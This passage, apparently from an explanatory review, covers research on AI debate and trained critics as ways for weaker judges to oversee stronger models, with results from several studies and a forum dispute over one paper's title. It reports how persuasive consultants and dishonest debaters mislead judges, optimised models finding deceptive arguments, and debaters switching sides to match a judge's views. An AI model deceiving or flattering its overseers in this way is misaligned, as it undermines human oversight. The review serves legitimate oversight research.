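Khan and colleagues prompted their critics but did not train them. Other researchers have since trained critics by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. An obvious approach is to reward a critic when its feedback leads to a correct answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this reward can make critics more helpful without making them better at judging whether an answer is correct.

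The critics were trained on mathematics problems. One model, the actor, solves a problem, the critic says whether the solution is right and comments on it, and the actor revises it. Only the critic is trained. When its reward depended on whether the revised answer was correct, or on how much the revision had improved correctness, the critic became too cautious. It got better at judging correct solutions but worse at judging wrong ones, and too often encouraged the actor to keep them. A different reward was highest when a wrong answer became right. With that reward, the critic got better at judging wrong solutions and corrected more mistakes, but it got worse at judging correct solutions and too often recommended changing them.

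The researchers also tested CTRL, a 2025 method from Xie and colleagues that rewards the critic only through the actor's results. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, an actor built on the small model Qwen2.5-3B reached 46.5% accuracy with a critic that had only learned from example critiques, and 53.5% with a CTRL critic. The two critics judged the original solutions about equally well, with 62.0% and 62.2% of their verdicts correct, so the actor's gain came from better advice.

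Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correct verdicts. In the second, it also earns one when the revised answer is right, and a penalty keeps it close to the first-stage critic. On the MATH benchmark, the same actor scored 36.9% without a critic, 46.1% with a CTRL critic and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The share of correct verdicts was 69.3% for CTRL and 82.8% for the two-stage critic. When the researchers supplied the correct verdict, accuracy rose to 53.3%, so the critic's remaining misjudgements lowered the actor's accuracy by almost five points.

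A critic can help a model more capable than itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models criticise the answers of larger ones. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that solved only 40% by itself raised a stronger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. On an instruction-following test, another weak critic raised accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1%.

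Bad critiques could cancel the benefit of revising. On a set of difficult science questions, the researchers counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. The strong model solved 83.8% without critiques and 90.4% with them, but only 83.3% when the researchers deliberately gave it critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Revision also takes more computation, because the strong model answers twice in each attempt. For the same number of strong-model answers, eight revised attempts solved more questions than 16 unrevised ones (86.4% to 83.8%), but four revised attempts solved fewer than eight unrevised ones (77.3% to 81.3%).

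Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model using only critiques that were relevant and useful and that led to a correct revised answer. The debate method has a similar test for relevance and usefulness, but no equivalent test for correctness. Without an answer key, the closest substitute would be to check whether the new argument persuades the judge more often than the old one, which again measures persuasiveness.

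The results from mathematics suggest that training a feedback critic on wins would not teach it to recognise the truth. Even rewards based on correct answers did not reliably teach critics to do so, and winning is less closely connected to correctness. In a debate with assigned answers, the critic would get the same reward for helping a false answer win as for helping a true one win.

A proposer, by contrast, can change its solution, so a critic that notices a mistake can help it reach the correct answer. But if the reward is the judge's approval, advice that makes the mistake harder to notice could earn just as much. Developers could first train the critic to give correct verdicts on questions with known answers, as in the first stage of Critique-RL, and then use it on questions whose answers they don't know. Some evidence suggests that such training carries over to new problems. Critics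 trained by Xi and colleagues raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% on one set of mathematics problems they had not trained on, and from 15.1% to 16.8% on a harder set. Xi and colleagues did not test whether a critic would keep this ability if developers then trained it to help a debater win.

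## What happened to judges' accuracy as debaters became more persuasive

Selecting and revising arguments helps debaters win, but a debate is useful only if the judge reaches the right answer. Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. When a single consultant advised the judge, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. They ran the experiments on one task between November 2023 and January 2024, using models from that period, and some readers questioned how far the result extends beyond that task.

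### From tournament ratings to judge accuracy

The 20 debaters in the tournament were seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3, an older Anthropic model, with different amounts of sampling and revision. Their Elo ratings came from cross-play on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

Each debater then debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions, again with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Khan and colleagues changed the questions to check that any link between ratings and accuracy would hold beyond the set that produced the ratings. The judge picked the correct answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings, and the correlation was strong.

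Judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive because higher-rated debaters had a larger gap between their rating when arguing for the correct answer and their rating when arguing for an incorrect one. Accuracy in self-play depends on this gap, not on overall persuasiveness, so greater persuasiveness alone would not have raised it.

Suppose a debater has a rating of 50 when it defends correct answers and −50 when it defends incorrect ones. The Elo formula predicts that the judge will be right 64% of the time. Then suppose better arguments raise the first rating by 150 points and the second by 50. The debater is now more persuasive on both sides, but the gap between its ratings has grown from 100 points to 200, so the judge's predicted accuracy rises to 76%.

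The correct side's advantage in the debates grew even though best-of-N had more room to improve arguments for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues did not isolate the cause. A plausible one is that a story usually contains more evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, so a debater that searches the story well gains more when arguing for the right answer.

Accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same self-play debates, so the pattern did not depend on GPT-4-Turbo being the judge. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater. Its judgments also produced a wider range of debater ratings, which suggests that it was better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

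But the self-play result applies only to equally matched debaters. In one tournament match, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 won 18.1% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, averaged over both assignments. Even if it lost every debate in which it defended the wrong answer, it won at most 36.2% of those in which it defended the right one, so the judge did worse in those debates than by guessing. Making only one debater more persuasive can therefore make the judge much less accurate when that debater is wrong.

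### Why persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate

For their main comparison of debate and consultancy, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 in both roles. The table shows the percentage of questions the judges answered correctly.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing from the question and reading the text. With consultancy, the model judge was only slightly more accurate than with no arguments.

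Khan and colleagues then varied the consultants' persuasiveness with best-of-N and critique-and-refinement. As N increased, consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more persuasiveness than those arguing for the right one, and judges' accuracy fell.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. Let c be the share of questions on which a consultant persuades the judge when it has the correct answer, and i the share when it has the incorrect answer. The consultant's win rate w is the average of the two. The judge is right when it accepts a correct consultant or rejects an incorrect one, so

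w = (c + i)/2

accuracy = (c + 1 − i)/2 = ½ + c − w

Since c cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − w. The judge's accuracy can reach 90% if the consultant wins 60% of the time, but only 60% if the consultant wins 90% of the time. Self-play debate has no such limit because one copy always wins and the other loses, so the win rate stays at 50%.

In a small replication, the consultant came close to this limit. For *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, without best-of-N, on 40 questions per condition. The judge sided with the correct consultant on 39 questions and with the incorrect one on 27. This 82.5% win rate caps accuracy at 67.5%, and the judge was right on 52 of the 80 questions, or 65%. (Fleming's table lists the average as 57.5%, which doesn't match its rows.) The correct consultant could win only one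 more question, so any large improvement in persuasiveness would have had to come from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues gave a similar explanation. The models had been trained on human approval, so they already argued well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones. With optimisation, they could find deceptive arguments they would not otherwise have used, and in consultancy nobody was there to answer those arguments.

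More capable judge models were clearly more accurate in debates but barely more accurate in consultancies. Taking the majority of several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by four percentage points in debates but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancies. A majority vote removes random mistakes, but the judge still lacks any evidence that the consultant left out.

### The trial with human judges

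In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described an earlier study in which people judged debates about these stories, with half of New York University's debate team hired to argue. The study introduced the comparison between debate and consultancy, and its judges did significantly better with debate. But according to Khan and colleagues, it found no benefit when language models were the debaters. Khan and colleagues therefore needed to show that people could learn something from debates between models.

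The researchers recruited 30 people through a crowdworking platform and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the correct answers afterwards. They then kept 21, choosing those who tended to agree with the other judges and wrote good explanations. They did not select judges by accuracy, because a real oversight problem would have no answer key. The test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements, and judges received no feedback on their answers during the test.

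Each judge worked with static and interactive versions of both debate and consultancy. In the static versions, the judge read a finished transcript; in the consultancy transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant. In the interactive versions, the judge could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions, but the evidence was much stronger for the static version (p = 0.001) than for the interactive one (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debates, which surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever seems most uncertain.

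The 60% baseline for people who saw no arguments came from a separate experiment with 480 judgements on 24 questions. These questions may have been easier or harder than those in the main test, so the 28-point gain over the baseline is less certain than the 10-point gain over consultancy.

People were also good at knowing when to trust their verdicts on debates. They gave each verdict a confidence of up to 95%. In static debates, the verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debates reached 95–98%. People were generally underconfident in debates, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident.

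### What went wrong when people chose the wrong answer

Judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories to find out why. They could assign more than one cause to each mistake, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

| Main causes of wrong verdicts | Consultancies (%) | Debates (%) |
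|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the incorrect consultant | 74 | – |
| Correct side chose poor evidence | 13 | 67 |
| Correct debater did not answer the opponent properly | – | 26 |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 5 | 26 |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11 | 25 |
| Judge believed an incorrect consultant without plausible evidence | 14 | – |

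In consultancy, the judge's main difficulty was deciding what to conclude when the consultant offered no contrary evidence. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could quote passages that seemed to support it and avoid those that disproved it. If the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, this could mean either that none existed or that the consultant was hiding it.

In debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer usually had access to the information the judge needed but failed to use it. It often did not quote a passage from the story that proved its answer or refuted its opponent, and sometimes it repeated a quotation it had already used instead. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, not the judges, were the main limit on accuracy.

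This supports the idea that better debaters would help, since a debater that found the missing passage could reverse many of the wrong verdicts. But the same improvement would also make the debater arguing for the wrong answer more skilled, and that debater might win some of the 88% of debates that judges had decided correctly. An analysis of only the wrong verdicts cannot measure this effect.

The researchers therefore also tried weaker debaters. They collected 519 judgements on 32 new questions, using Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. These debaters had ratings of 79 and −60 respectively, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main trial. As expected from the tournament results, people were less accurate with the weaker debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models.

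The evidence from human judges is much more limited than the evidence from model judges. Each experiment used different questions, so harder questions may explain some of the drop in accuracy with weaker debaters. Human judges were also about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, despite the debaters' different ratings. So the trial shows that people judged less accurately with weaker debaters than with GPT-4 models, but it doesn't reproduce the steady rise in accuracy seen with model judges.

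### Whether persuasiveness caused the improvement

The tournament was meant to show what happens when developers optimise debaters for the judge's approval. But the strongest predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was its underlying model, not the number of arguments it sampled. The five versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo took the last five places in the ranking that combined all three judges. Many of the 20 points in the correlation therefore represent versions of the same few models.

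The trend could have another explanation. A more capable model understands the story better, quotes it more accurately and follows the opponent's argument more closely. These abilities could make it more persuasive and, separately, make its debates more informative. The tournament would then show that judges benefit from capable debaters, but not that they benefit when developers push a given debater to win more often.

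Comparing versions of one model is a better test because its underlying ability stays fixed. Khan and colleagues did this separately for Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-N, and again found that accuracy rose with win rate. This is the most relevant evidence on optimisation, but it covers a narrow range of persuasiveness, since GPT-4-Turbo's hardly changed beyond eight candidates.

Other results suggest that judges could be highly accurate even when debaters used little or no selection. Before the main human trial, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with GPT-4 models. The first used no selection, and later ones varied the selection, the prompts and the length of arguments. People's accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%, including in the final test with best-of-16. Fleming also used no selection, and the judge was right in 33 of 40 debates (82.5%), compared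 with 16 of 40 questions without arguments. The standard error on the debate figure is about six percentage points, so it is compatible with the 76% from the larger study. None of these comparisons changed only the number of candidate arguments on the same questions, so they cannot rule out a modest gain from selection. They do suggest that most of the benefit came from having two capable models argue opposite sides.

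The gain from selection also depended on which model selected the arguments. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to select them and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lower and the link between ratings and accuracy was weaker. They attributed this to the two models' different preferences.

GPT-4-Base's bias towards one answer position may also have made it poor at selecting arguments for any judge. As the researchers acknowledged, reusing the tournament ratings also weakens the comparison, because a debater's persuasiveness may change when another model selects its arguments.

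The researchers argued that a mismatch between the model selecting arguments and the model judging them does not undermine the main result, because accuracy rose with debater ratings even when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates whose arguments GPT-4-Turbo had selected. This is a fair reply to the concern that the trend held for only one judge, but it leaves more doubt about how much best-of-N would help a human judge. In the trial with weaker debaters, people and models seemed to find different things persuasive, and a developer who wants to help people judge would still have to use a model in their place to select arguments.

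The debaters' training also tends to make models honest, so some of the correct side's advantage may come from models being unpractised or reluctant liars rather than from any general difficulty in defending a falsehood. If a model had learned to deceive, it might argue both sides equally well, and the judge's accuracy would then fall towards 50%. Khan and colleagues said it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They tried GPT-4 without the usual training as a debater, but it followed instructions very badly. Fleming planned to use an untuned Llama model for the same reason but could not get the modified code to work.

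The debaters could also prove that their quotations were genuine, so the result applies to debates whose evidence fits into short quotations that a program can verify. Many real disputes depend instead on a long calculation, a large body of research, or knowledge that a model cannot cite.

### The dispute over the title and abstract

On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, one commenter praised the study but thought its abstract overstated the results. The original abstract said that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions, without mentioning that the finding came from one task. The commenter objected that the judges were about as capable as the debaters and lacked only the story. Future supervisors may also be worse at reasoning than the systems they supervise, and success with a hidden story does not show that debate can close that gap.

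The commenter also pointed out that debate had failed in the researchers' earlier attempts on other tasks. Readers should therefore take the result as an example of debate working, not as a test on a task chosen in advance. If researchers try several tasks and report mainly on the one that succeeds, that success is weaker evidence of how the method will do on the next task.

Valentine, a co-author of the study, agreed that the abstract needed more caveats. He confirmed that the team first tried tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. Judges weaker than GPT-4 were not good enough to benefit from the debates. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, the transcripts mostly added noise on questions it could already answer, and on the rest, the debaters didn't know enough to make a valid case. He did not consider these failures strong evidence against debate, because the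 team had spent only a few weeks on these tasks and had not trained any models. He also acknowledged that they had tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY.

A later version of the abstract by Khan and colleagues begins its main finding, that debate helps judges, with the words "On the QuALITY comprehension task". The version published in the conference proceedings lacks this qualification. The later version adds no qualification to its next sentence, which is about optimising debaters for persuasiveness.

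Another commenter objected to the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, because someone working on AI policy who read only the title might think the researchers had established a general rule. Changing "Leads" to "Led" would have limited the claim to one set of experiments. The first commenter thought the title was acceptable, since titles often express the broader idea that a study supports and adding conditions would make them long and confusing. The researchers kept the original title.

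In the consultancy experiments in "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers", where the model has no opponent, a more persuasive model made the judge less accurate. A hurried reader could miss this and take the title to mean that persuasive AI is good for the truth. The title does specify debating, but it leaves out that the debaters were equally skilled, their quotations were verified and the story was hidden from the judge. The evidence comes only from debates that met all three conditions.

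In the same discussion, another reader was surprised that nobody had trained the debaters to persuade. Others replied that best-of-N is a reasonable approximation of training, though one of them limited this claim to moderate amounts of training.

Once stronger models became available, Valentine wanted to see them debate in front of GPT-4, with no hidden text, on questions where they did much better than GPT-4 alone. If the debates did not improve GPT-4's answers, he would become less confident in debate as a method. He also said he would not be surprised if human debaters who knew their judge was a language model found strange strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He thought this would reveal more about the weaknesses of current models as judges than about debate itself.

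## Results with other tasks and other judges

In the QuALITY debates, the judge could not read the story, but the debaters could supply the missing parts by quoting it. Other judges can see everything the debaters see but lack the skill to work out the answer. For example, someone who cannot program could read every line of a faulty program without finding the fault, and debaters could not settle the matter just by quoting the code. Researchers have since tested whether debate helps this kind of judge with questions about code, mathematics, logic and science. The results are much less consistent than those on QuALITY.

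### Nine tasks and four judges in 2024

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy and with judges who read no arguments, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Five "closed" tasks had no hidden text and covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, general academic knowledge and very difficult science questions. The ninth used college-level questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued in the main experiments, and the judges were Gemma7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. These models are now several generations old.

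On tasks with a hidden text, debate made every judge more accurate than it was without arguments, except Gemma7B, the weakest. On the closed tasks, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited (p = 0.037). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemma7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with a debate than without one. The researchers thought that Gemma7B was too weak to learn from the arguments and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had little to learn because it was as capable as the debaters. They also suggested that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which gives them little practice at judging debates.

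Debate beat consultancy on the closed tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argued for the answer it would have given if asked directly. On closed tasks, this answer was correct 84% of the time. Judges usually believed the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In debates, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more correct ones. This trade-off may be worthwhile for someone using the verdicts as a training reward, because rewarding a model's wrong answers reinforces its existing mistakes.

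To study persuasiveness, the researchers rated the four models giving one argument each and a fifth debater, Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 also judged 512 one-round debates between them. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, debaters with higher ratings made the judge more accurate. On closed tasks, ratings were closer together and accuracy varied little. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, but on closed tasks this advantage did not clearly grow as ratings rose. Best-of-4 selection did not clearly improve accuracy, which the researchers called a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

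The judge's mistakes help to explain why. Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, half of them about formal logic. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. By contrast, when people judged the QuALITY debates wrongly, the correct side had usually chosen poor evidence, so a better debater might have won.

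The other 12 mistakes, on questions about common misconceptions, had more varied causes. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. In two others, it drew an inattentive judge's attention to an incomplete part of the question. A more skilful honest debater might have prevented some of these mistakes, but a more skilful dishonest debater might also have found more ambiguities to use.

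Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference either. In later training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn for the proposer helped with a judge they had deliberately weakened, but not with their standard one.

### Judges who believed one side must be right

Debaters who write their own solutions can both be wrong, which can't happen when they are assigned one right and one wrong answer. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published a study on LessWrong in which the debaters chose their own positions and the judge could rule that both solutions were right or both wrong. The tasks were BigCodeBench+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, whose puzzles require the solver to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated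 with Qwen3-4B as judge.

The researchers tested debates with two proposers and debates with one proposer and a critic. The judge saw the solutions, followed by two rounds of speeches. The 16 conditions combined two tasks, two pairs of models, the two debate formats, and speeches chosen with or without best-of-4 selection. Verdicts were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Judges who saw only the solutions were at least as accurate in nearly every condition.

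Debate harmed the judge's accuracy most when both proposers were wrong. On BigCodeBench+ with the GPT-5 models, the judge was right in 11% of such cases after a debate and 62% after two separate consultancies. Each debater confidently answered the other's objections, and the judge seemed to conclude that one of them must be right. Across all the programming problems, judges accepted 30% of wrong solutions when they saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate.

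Consultancy changed only 4.6% of the verdicts that judges reached from the solutions alone, whereas debate changed 21%. About three-quarters of the changes after debate made the judge less accurate, so debate made roughly 16% of all verdicts worse.

Selecting speeches gave a more encouraging result on ARC-AGI. The solutions stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the arguments. The table shows how accurately GPT-5-nano judged a single proposer's work.

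| Format on ARC-AGI | One speech (%) | Best of four speeches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| Debate | 72.6 | 80.1 |

Selection helped debate 10.5 points more than it helped consultancy. With the Qwen models, the difference was 8.8 points. With selection, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions after debates but not after consultancy. On the programming problems, selection helped consultancy about two points more than debate with either pair of models. The four comparisons with two proposers showed no significant difference.

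Elasky and Nakasako suggested that debate gains more on hard tasks because the debaters disagree more often and their arguments vary more in quality. GPT-5-mini's two proposers were both correct in 82% of the programming rounds and 44% of the ARC-AGI rounds, so there were fewer mistakes to expose in the programming rounds. But selection changed debate from losing to winning in only one condition, and they treated selection as only a loose substitute for training, which could also change the solutions.

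### A critic that judged better than the judge

The researchers' next study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), had a more positive result. It tested only debates with one proposer and a critic. The critic could agree with the solution, so it acted more as an independent checker than as an opponent. The study used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. Most of the models were also stronger than in the previous study.

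They replaced accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions the judge put in that class that belong there) and recall (the share of solutions belonging in that class that the judge put there). If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 0.43, because its F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero.

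The table gives the change in macro-F1, in hundredths, when the researchers replaced consultancy with debate. The last two columns cover a sample of correct verdicts and show how often the judge checked the solution for itself instead of only summarising what the speakers had written.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
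| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. Macro-F1 can rise just because a judge rejects more solutions, even at random, but the judge would then also reject more correct ones. In these three pairings, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions after a debate than after consultancy and rejected about the same share of correct ones.

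Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings that improved, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was from the solution alone, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. How much better the debater was than the judge at solving the problems did not predict whether a pairing improved. On code, Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each solved about nine percentage points more problems than their judges, but only the Qwen judge benefited.

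The study covers only five pairings, and the two conditions were either both present or both absent in each, so it cannot show whether each condition is necessary. The evidence of checking is also indirect. The judges that improved came within 0.03 of the critic's own macro-F1 after reading it, which would also happen if they had simply copied a better critic.

The researchers tested how much the critic's advantage mattered by having Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, judge the larger Qwen debates. With this stronger judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancy but stayed at about 0.83 to 0.84 after debate, which shrank debate's lead from 0.140 to 0.033. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the lead by about half, to 0.073. With either change, the judge was better at assessing a one-sided case, and the critic had less to add.

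Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the pairings that improved. On code, a second consultant did not help the judge as much as a critic did, which suggests that the judge needed an independent assessment more than extra argument.

Several changes between the two studies could explain why debate did better in the second. Elasky and colleagues dropped the two-proposer format, in which judges had been especially likely to approve wrong solutions. But debate had usually trailed consultancy even with one proposer, so this change cannot be the whole explanation. The models, problems and measure of success also changed. Qwen3-4B, the only judge used in both studies, did not benefit from debate in either, even though the second used a much stronger debater. This fits the researchers' view that a judge must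 be capable enough to use the criticism, but they did not rerun the earlier experiments with better judges.

### The same kind of debate with human and model judges

People may use criticism differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two as judges on 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology. One pair was about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn and no hidden text to quote.

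The researchers prompted the debaters but did not train them or select among their arguments. They recorded each judge's choice before and after the debate and made sure that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one condition. Of those who read a debate alone and answered the same question again, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% after it (p = .028). With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

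The human result is encouraging but less certain than the title suggests. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so guessing again would also have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to establish that the nine-point difference in their final accuracy was more than chance. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but a low starting point cannot explain it.

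People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Accuracy was 61.3% among all the people who read debates and 74.0% among those who rated their confidence in their answer at 75 or more out of 100. When the researchers combined several people's answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further.

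The model judges' results varied widely. The table shows accuracy for judges that the researchers did not instruct to hold any particular belief.

| Model judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
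| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to help them and could still confuse them. To make their starting point more like that of the people, Carro and colleagues also told some judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Under this instruction, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instruction told judges both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if given strong reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model handled these conflicting demands more than how well it judged the arguments.

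The comparison between people and models is also uneven because the people had much more to learn. It is a reason to be cautious about replacing human judges with models, but it does not show that models in general are worse at learning from debates. The debaters' persuasiveness never changed, so the study cannot show whether more persuasive debaters would have helped either group.

### Arguing for and against a model's own beliefs

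Debaters also have beliefs of a kind, in that a model may give the same answer to a question however it is worded. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth, but a model assigned a false answer may "believe" it and so argue without a handicap. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separated belief from truth by using questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas.

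Four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its belief. Only 145 of the 300 questions were kept, because on the others at least one model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated each other on both sides of every remaining question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed.

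The researchers also gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against. GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against the belief as clearer and more relevant, even though arguments for the belief won more debates. The arguments against the belief also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

Carro and colleagues suggested that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. The judge's own opinions are a simpler explanation. On a typical question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side in about 84% of its verdicts on simultaneous debates, regardless of who was arguing. If it shared most of the debaters' beliefs, they would win more often when defending those beliefs, even with weaker arguments.

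When debaters could choose a side, they also adapted to the judge. If the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's belief, the model often switched to the side the judge would favour. Models rarely switched without this description. A debater that chooses its own side may therefore win by agreeing with the judge, without helping the judge work out which side is right.

### When greater persuasiveness helped

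Only some of these studies both varied the debaters' persuasiveness and measured judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that making evenly matched debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues saw a smaller effect on tasks with a hidden text and little or none on closed tasks. Elasky and Nakasako found that selecting speeches helped on difficult puzzles but not on programming problems the debaters could usually solve. The best evidence that persuasiveness can help without a hidden text therefore comes from one kind of puzzle and two pairs of small models.

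The 2026 studies by Elasky and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues compared debate with other formats but did not vary how persuasive the debaters were. They show that a judge can learn from an opposing or independent view when the judge does not already know the answer, when the critic knows more than the judge, and probably when the judge checks what it reads. These conditions may also matter for persuasive debaters, but neither study tested that. The prior-beliefs study did compare more and less persuasive arguments, but its questions had no correct answers, so it could not measure the judge's accuracy.

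Judges ended up about as accurate as their critics, which is a reason for caution about making critics more persuasive. If a judge adopts a critic's verdict because the critic is usually right, making the critic more convincing but no more correct would add little, and it could do harm because the judge would follow the critic more readily when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues could test this by having their critic write several opening statements and keeping the most persuasive, with the solutions and the critic's verdicts unchanged. If the judge then accepted more of the critic's mistakes without catching more of the proposer's, the extra persuasiveness would have made oversight worse.

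## Choosing arguments by how well they survive a reply

Arcadia Alignment's experiments use real attacks by a critic instead of Khan and colleagues' dummy reply, and the proposer keeps a solution that still convinces the judge after those attacks. The researchers wanted to preview the effects of training using little compute. They worried that, on questions whose answers are hard to check, debate training might make models convincing faster than it makes them correct, so they measured how often the proposer's chosen solution was correct rather than how often the judge was.

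### Working backwards from the end of the debate

For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions and the critic writes 50 critiques of each. In a longer version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to every critique. These texts form a tree, and each path through it is a complete short debate. At the end of each path, the judge answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. Its score for the solution comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", using the same formula that Saunders and colleagues used to rate critiques.

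A program then works backwards from these scores:

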